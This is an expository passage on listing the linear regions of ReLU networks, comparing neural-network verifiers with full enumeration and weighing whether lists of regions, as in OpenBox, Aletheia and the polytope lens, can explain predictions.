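If the limit is 18, the bound is inconclusive, but running the network at (10, 10) gives 19, which exceeds the limit. When neither a bound nor a search for violations is enough, α,β-CROWN splits the problem, for instance into one case where a neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and computes new bounds for each. Once a bound proves a case safe, that case needs no further splitting, however many regions it contains.

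This is why verifiers can handle inputs far too large for a list. An image network with 784 inputs and 100 first-layer neurons has at least 2¹⁰⁰ regions, but one sufficiently tight bound can cover them all. Ladner and colleagues describe benchmarks that include image classifiers with 3,072 to about 150,000 inputs, the largest with 138 million parameters. A typical question is whether the network's answer stays the same throughout a small box around one image. Verifiers in the competition attempt questions about networks of this size, but they can run out of time on a particular question.

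Teuber and colleagues measured how much time bounds can save when comparing networks. On nine pairs of small networks, visiting every piece took 54,390 seconds in total. Using bounds to discard groups of pieces reduced this to 1,553 seconds, about one thirty-fifth. The gain depended on the rule for deciding when to split and when to rely on a bound, and a poor rule took 19,191 seconds. Loose bounds can also make a neuron appear to switch where it doesn't, which leads to unnecessary splits.

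For a single yes-or-no question, trying a verifier first therefore usually makes sense. Listing is more attractive for networks with few inputs, especially for answering many questions about the same network. Hyperlyve listed the 39,835 regions of an ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds. At one millisecond per LP, each further question that needs one LP per region would take about 40 seconds on one processor, however close the answer is to the limit. A verifier has to start a new search for each question, and an answer close to the limit can require many splits.

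Listing is also useful when every violation matters, such as when counterexamples guide further training. Some verifiers can find every violation as an option. NNV, another entrant in the competition, has an exact mode that can construct the complete set of violating inputs. Even when every violation is needed, a program can use bounds to discard groups of regions that contain no violations and list only the rest.

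## Why a complete list can explain little

A program can use a complete list of regions to prove that a network's output never exceeds a limit. Two groups of researchers argue that the list can also explain individual predictions, such as why a network refused a loan or mistook a coat for a pullover, because each row contains the exact formula for every prediction in its region.

### The formula as an explanation

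*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents OpenBox, a method that computes the affine formula of every region containing a training example. OpenBox explains a prediction by giving the coefficients in the formula for the input's region. In an image classifier, for example, each pixel has a coefficient for each class.

Chu and colleagues want explanations to be exact, meaning they reproduce the network's output, and consistent, meaning similar inputs get similar explanations. They compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. OpenBox matched the network's predictions on all 1,200 test images. LIME's predictions differed from the network's, and some were below 0 or above 1, although they were meant to be probabilities. About half of the images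 lay in the same region as their nearest neighbour, so OpenBox gave each of them the same explanation as its neighbour.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, built a similar toolkit called Aletheia. Two of the five authors worked at the bank Wells Fargo, and the paper's case study is about predicting defaults on home loans. A bank has to check that each variable affects the prediction in the expected direction. For instance, a lower credit score should raise the predicted risk of default.

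Like OpenBox, Aletheia lists only the regions that contain training examples.

| Task | Method | Inputs | Hidden layers | Training examples | Regions listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in the plane | OpenBox | 2 | 4, 16, 2 | 20,000 | 266 |
| Ankle boots or bags | OpenBox | 784 | 8, 2 | 8,000 | 78 |
| Coats or pullovers | OpenBox | 784 | 8, 2 | 8,000 | 23 |
| A wave with one variable | Aletheia | 1 | 4 of 40 | 1,600 | 64 |
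| Two concentric circles | Aletheia | 2 | 4 of 40 | 1,600 | 530 |
| Boston house prices | Aletheia | 13 | 2 of 20 | about 400 | 155 |
| FICO credit data | Aletheia | 35 | 4 of 40 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |
| Home loans | Aletheia | 55 | 2 of 5 | about 6,600 | 62 |

Drammis and colleagues regard algorithms that list every region as the first step towards understanding how networks work and why they fail.

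### Exact formulas and simulatability

Chu and colleagues call a model interpretable if it provides its decision features, meaning these coefficients, in closed form. By that definition, a list of a billion formulas is interpretable. Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposed a stricter test, under which a model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. A linear model with very many inputs, or a very long list of rules, can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

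The home-loan network shows how little a list may help with this. A prediction takes 305 multiplications, which a patient person could do by hand. The formula in one row takes only 55, but the person must first find the right row. The obvious way to find it is to work out which of the ten neurons are active, which takes 300 of the 305 multiplications.

The list becomes useful once the person has found the row. The same 55 coefficients apply throughout the region, so they give the exact effect of any change to the input that stays inside it, which the network's weights don't show directly.

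### Nearly one row per example

The FICO list has 7,423 rows for about 7,900 training examples, so at least 6,900 rows cover only one example each. In 98.2% of the rows, the region contains only one example or all its examples have the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the formulas in such small regions unreliable. One example can show whether the output is right at that point, but not whether the 35 slopes are right.

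Someone asking about one prediction needs only one row, so a long list can still be useful if most examples share a few rows. In the home-loan network, the four largest regions contain 60% of the training examples. After Chu and colleagues retrained their image networks with constraints that keep the weights non-negative and push many of them to zero, one region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images for coats and pullovers.

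Chu and colleagues suggest that this network sets aside a few awkward images so that a single formula can separate the rest. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. The formula correctly classifies 89.4% of the images in its region, or 88% of all 8,000 images. Ordinary logistic regression, a single linear classifier, was right for 84.7%. Setting aside 126 images could account for less than 1.5 percentage points of the difference, so most of the gain must come from a better linear formula.

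Such constraints also shorten the list. The number of regions fell from 78 to 3 for boots and bags, and from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers, with almost no change in test accuracy. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that a sparse network for the concentric circles needed only about ten non-trivial formulas, compared with the 530 regions in Aletheia's network. The paper still rates sparse ReLU networks higher for local interpretability (four stars) than for global interpretability (two and a half). Adding the constraints requires training a new network, so they don't help explain one already in use.

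A program can also read a long list and report a short answer. If the coefficient of credit score in a default model is negative or zero in every region of a complete list, raising the score can never raise the predicted risk while the other inputs stay the same. A list of only the regions that contain training data can't guarantee this, because raising a person's score may lead through unlisted regions. New inputs can fall into those regions too. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) mentions a compression method by Trimmel and colleagues that keeps only the regions with training data and recovers only part of the original network's performance.

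### A short rule behind a million rows

A list can be long even when the function has a short description. Applying the tent map 20 times gives a function with 1,048,576 linear pieces between 0 and 1. "Fold the interval in half 20 times" describes the whole function, but no entry in the list contains this rule.

In this case, a reader could recover a rule from the list. If we number the rows in order of increasing x, starting with 0, the output in row j is 2²⁰x − j when j is even and j + 1 − 2²⁰x when j is odd. This rule replaces the whole table. The pattern is easy to see because the rows have a natural order, which they lack when the network has several inputs. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every possible table.

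The opposite case is a function of one variable with n pieces whose corners and values are random. The list can describe it with 2n numbers, namely the positions of the n − 1 corners and the values at the corners and both ends. A ReLU network with fewer than 2n weights and biases cannot compute such a function, except for special choices of the 2n numbers. There is no simpler rule to find, because the list is already about as short as an exact description can be.

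Trained networks often have far more formula coefficients than weights.

| Network | Weights and biases | Coefficients in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 316 | 3,472 |
| FICO credit data | 6,401 | 267,228 |

The network is therefore a much shorter exact description than its list of regions, even when the list has only 62 rows. But a reader can understand each row of the list without the others.

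When Sudjianto and colleagues merged similar rows for the FICO data, they were left with a single logistic regression with 36 coefficients, and they concluded that the deep network was unnecessarily complicated for the task. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models had 1.55 formulas on average and predicted slightly better than the networks. The single regression explains the data well, but it doesn't explain the original network, whose 7,423 formulas can give a different answer for the same customer.

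### Neighbouring rows that barely differ

Crossing a facet normally switches one neuron, so we can calculate exactly how much the formula changes. Let z(x) be that neuron's preactivation and u the effect of its output on the network's output, with all other neurons in their current states. The formulas on the two sides differ by

u · z(x).

If u is zero, the formula doesn't change. In the three-neuron network, this happens between regions 100 and 110, because the last neuron is inactive in both. If u is small, the two rows are nearly the same, and a reader learns almost nothing from the boundary between them.

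Gamba and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy in image classifiers. They followed 1,024 closed paths, each through slightly shifted copies of one CIFAR-10 training image. Along each path they counted the regions and measured the output's absolute deviation from a straight line. For a segment from x₀ to x₁, the absolute deviation is the area between the network's output and the straight line that joins its values at the two ends.

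The number of regions was a poor predictor of the deviation. Across the training setups, their rank correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. When the networks had to memorise more wrong labels, the deviation almost always rose, but the region count rose in ResNet18 and fell in VGG8.

The clearest result came from making ResNet18 wider, with 20% of the training labels wrong. The region count kept rising with width, but the deviation and the test error both peaked at the width where the network could first memorise all the labels, then fell. Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions become more alike in very wide networks. They infer this from the deviation and don't compare the regions' formulas directly.

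Absolute deviation also misses some differences between functions, so it can't replace the region count as a general measure of complexity. For example, the tent map has an absolute deviation of ½ between 0 and 1 whether we apply it once or 20 times, although the number of linear pieces rises from 2 to more than a million.

The training technique also affects where the boundaries lie. Huchette and colleagues report that batch normalisation tends to produce regions of similar size, while dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, produces more regions near the decision boundary. This is another reason not to treat each boundary as a meaningful distinction in the task.

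The natural way to shorten the list is to merge similar rows. Aletheia groups nearby regions with similar coefficients, adds small groups to larger neighbours and fits a new linear model to the data in each group. In the home-loan example, this reduced 62 regions to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. (The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter.) But for the concentric circles, merging lowered the average AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) also found that clustering regions preserved much of a network's performance.

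After merging, the formulas only approximate the network's outputs. One way to bound the error is to reuse an existing formula instead of fitting a new one. If region B is bounded and we replace its formula with region A's, we can find the largest error anywhere in B by solving two linear programs per output. For example, if we use region 111's formula, x + y − 1, in the triangle 110, the largest error is 1, at the corner (0, 0).

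Small differences between neighbouring regions can still add up. A network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 with 1,000 equally long linear pieces. The slope changes by only 0.002 from one piece to the next, but it rises from nearly 0 to nearly 2 overall. Merging pieces therefore can't reduce the list to a few rows without a visible loss of accuracy, and "the output is roughly x squared" explains more than any row in it.

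### Coefficients without concepts

Even a single row can be hard to understand if its inputs mean little on their own. An image classifier's formula gives each pixel a coefficient, but a reader wants to know about collars and sleeves. For boots and bags, Chu and colleagues found that the coefficients highlighted recognisable parts, such as the ankle and heel of the boot. For coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart, they describe the coefficients as "cluttered" and possibly hard to understand. The constrained network's coefficients were clearer and highlighted the coat's collar and the pullover's shoulders.

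The names "collar" and "shoulder" come from a person looking at the picture of the coefficients, not from the formula. If the coat moved a few pixels to the left, the same coefficients would fall on different parts of it. The shifted image might also lie in another region with a different formula.

A region's coefficients can mislead even when the inputs have clear meanings, because they describe the network only inside that region. At the point (0.4, 0.3), the three-neuron network outputs 0 and both coefficients are 0. A reader could conclude from these exact coefficients that neither input matters, but raising both inputs to 0.6 moves the point into region 111 and changes the output to 0.2.

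Chu and colleagues deal with this by also explaining the region's boundaries. Each boundary's coefficients show what keeps an input in the region. In the constrained network for boots and bags, the largest region has only two boundaries that matter. The coefficients of one resemble a boot and those of the other a bag, so a reader can make sense of both. A region with dozens of facets in 784 dimensions would need dozens of such pictures.

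### The same function from different networks

A table of affine pieces describes what a network computes, but different networks can compute the same function in different ways. For the 20-fold tent map, one network folds the interval repeatedly, using 20 layers of two neurons. Another could use a single layer with about a million neurons, one for nearly every corner. Both have the same table of affine pieces between 0 and 1, so the table doesn't show whether a network learned to fold or memorised a million corners.

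A list of activation regions contains more information because it records which neurons are active in each region. In the deep network, each row's pattern shows which half of the interval the value was in before each fold, while in the shallow network it shows how many corners lie to the left of the input. Reading the patterns this way still requires knowing from the weights what each neuron computes.

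The shape of a boundary can also help identify which layer a neuron belongs to, because only boundaries from later layers bend. Huchette and colleagues describe methods that use this to reconstruct a network. This is valuable to someone who can only query the network, but someone who made the list from its weights already has the network the methods would reconstruct.

*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* compares two networks trained on the same problem and finds a linear map between their regions' affine functions that keeps accuracy high. The paper interprets this as a sign that the networks solve the problem by similar methods. The result is weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests, because two accurate networks must give mostly the same answers, and their affine functions could correspond even if their internal steps differed.

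### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) looks for meaning in groups of regions rather than individual ones. The paper starts from problems with the usual units of explanation, neurons and directions. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. A direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, often has a clearer meaning, but that meaning can change when the activations grow or shrink, because other neurons then switch on or off.

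Black and colleagues divide the space of a hidden layer's activations into regions, which they call polytopes. Within one region, the rest of the network computes a single affine formula, so moving in a given direction has the same effect throughout. Neighbouring regions usually have similar formulas, since only one neuron switches on or off between them. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature, the basic unit of meaning in a network, is a group of nearby regions with similar formulas. Nearby points are more likely to have related meanings in this space than in the space of pixels.

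They tested three predictions, mainly on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2:

- **Groups of nearby activations should have a single meaning.** Most of the clusters they found did, for example clusters for particular animals or for strings of DNA. Clustering by activation pattern alone also worked. But directions found with a standard method turned out to be largely single-meaning too, so this result doesn't show that regions are the better unit.
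- **Boundaries should be denser between different classes than within one class.** This was true in the trained image classifier and not in an untrained one. The difference was small but grew towards the output.
- **A direction should change its meaning where boundaries are dense.** The evidence supported this only in part. When Black and colleagues scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries.

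GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function, so its patterns record only the signs of preactivations and don't mark regions with exact formulas. Any success with these patterns is evidence that they are a useful summary, but not that a list of affine functions would be useful.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gains outweighed the drawbacks. A direction that is valid everywhere is much simpler than one that is valid only locally, and they had no way to break a network into groups of regions that a person could understand one at a time.

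The proposal did not become the standard approach. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who had helped write it, published early results on sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Much of the field then adopted this method, which again uses directions as its units. Work on regions has continued, and Gaines and Bi list explainability and the study of toxicity in language models among its applications.

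### Where a list does explain

With one input, the list is a graph. The 64 formulas for the wave are line segments, and the plot shows where the network follows the true curve and where it doesn't. With two inputs, a map of the regions can serve the same purpose. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots every region of small trained networks with exact boundaries. The patterns resemble the training data, in more detail for five layers than for two. For a function chosen to provoke overfitting, the map shows clusters of tiny regions near the centre, which would be hard to spot in a table of coefficients.

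With more inputs than we can plot, a list explains most when it has few rows and its inputs have names. The merged home-loan model meets both conditions:

| Group | Share of loans | Share that defaulted | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 85% | 46% | Credit score and loan size relative to the home's value |
| Low credit quality | 11% | 90% | Whether the borrower is currently behind on payments |
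| High credit quality | 3% | 15% | Whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis |

The default rates are high because Sudjianto and colleagues balanced the data to have equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults. A loan officer can check each row against experience and object if a coefficient has the wrong sign. But the original network still assigns each loan to a group, and that part of the decision is as hard to explain as before. Sudjianto and colleagues also built a replacement network with a single layer of three neurons, and its test AUC was 0.837. By Lipton's test, that network is simple enough to follow without a list.
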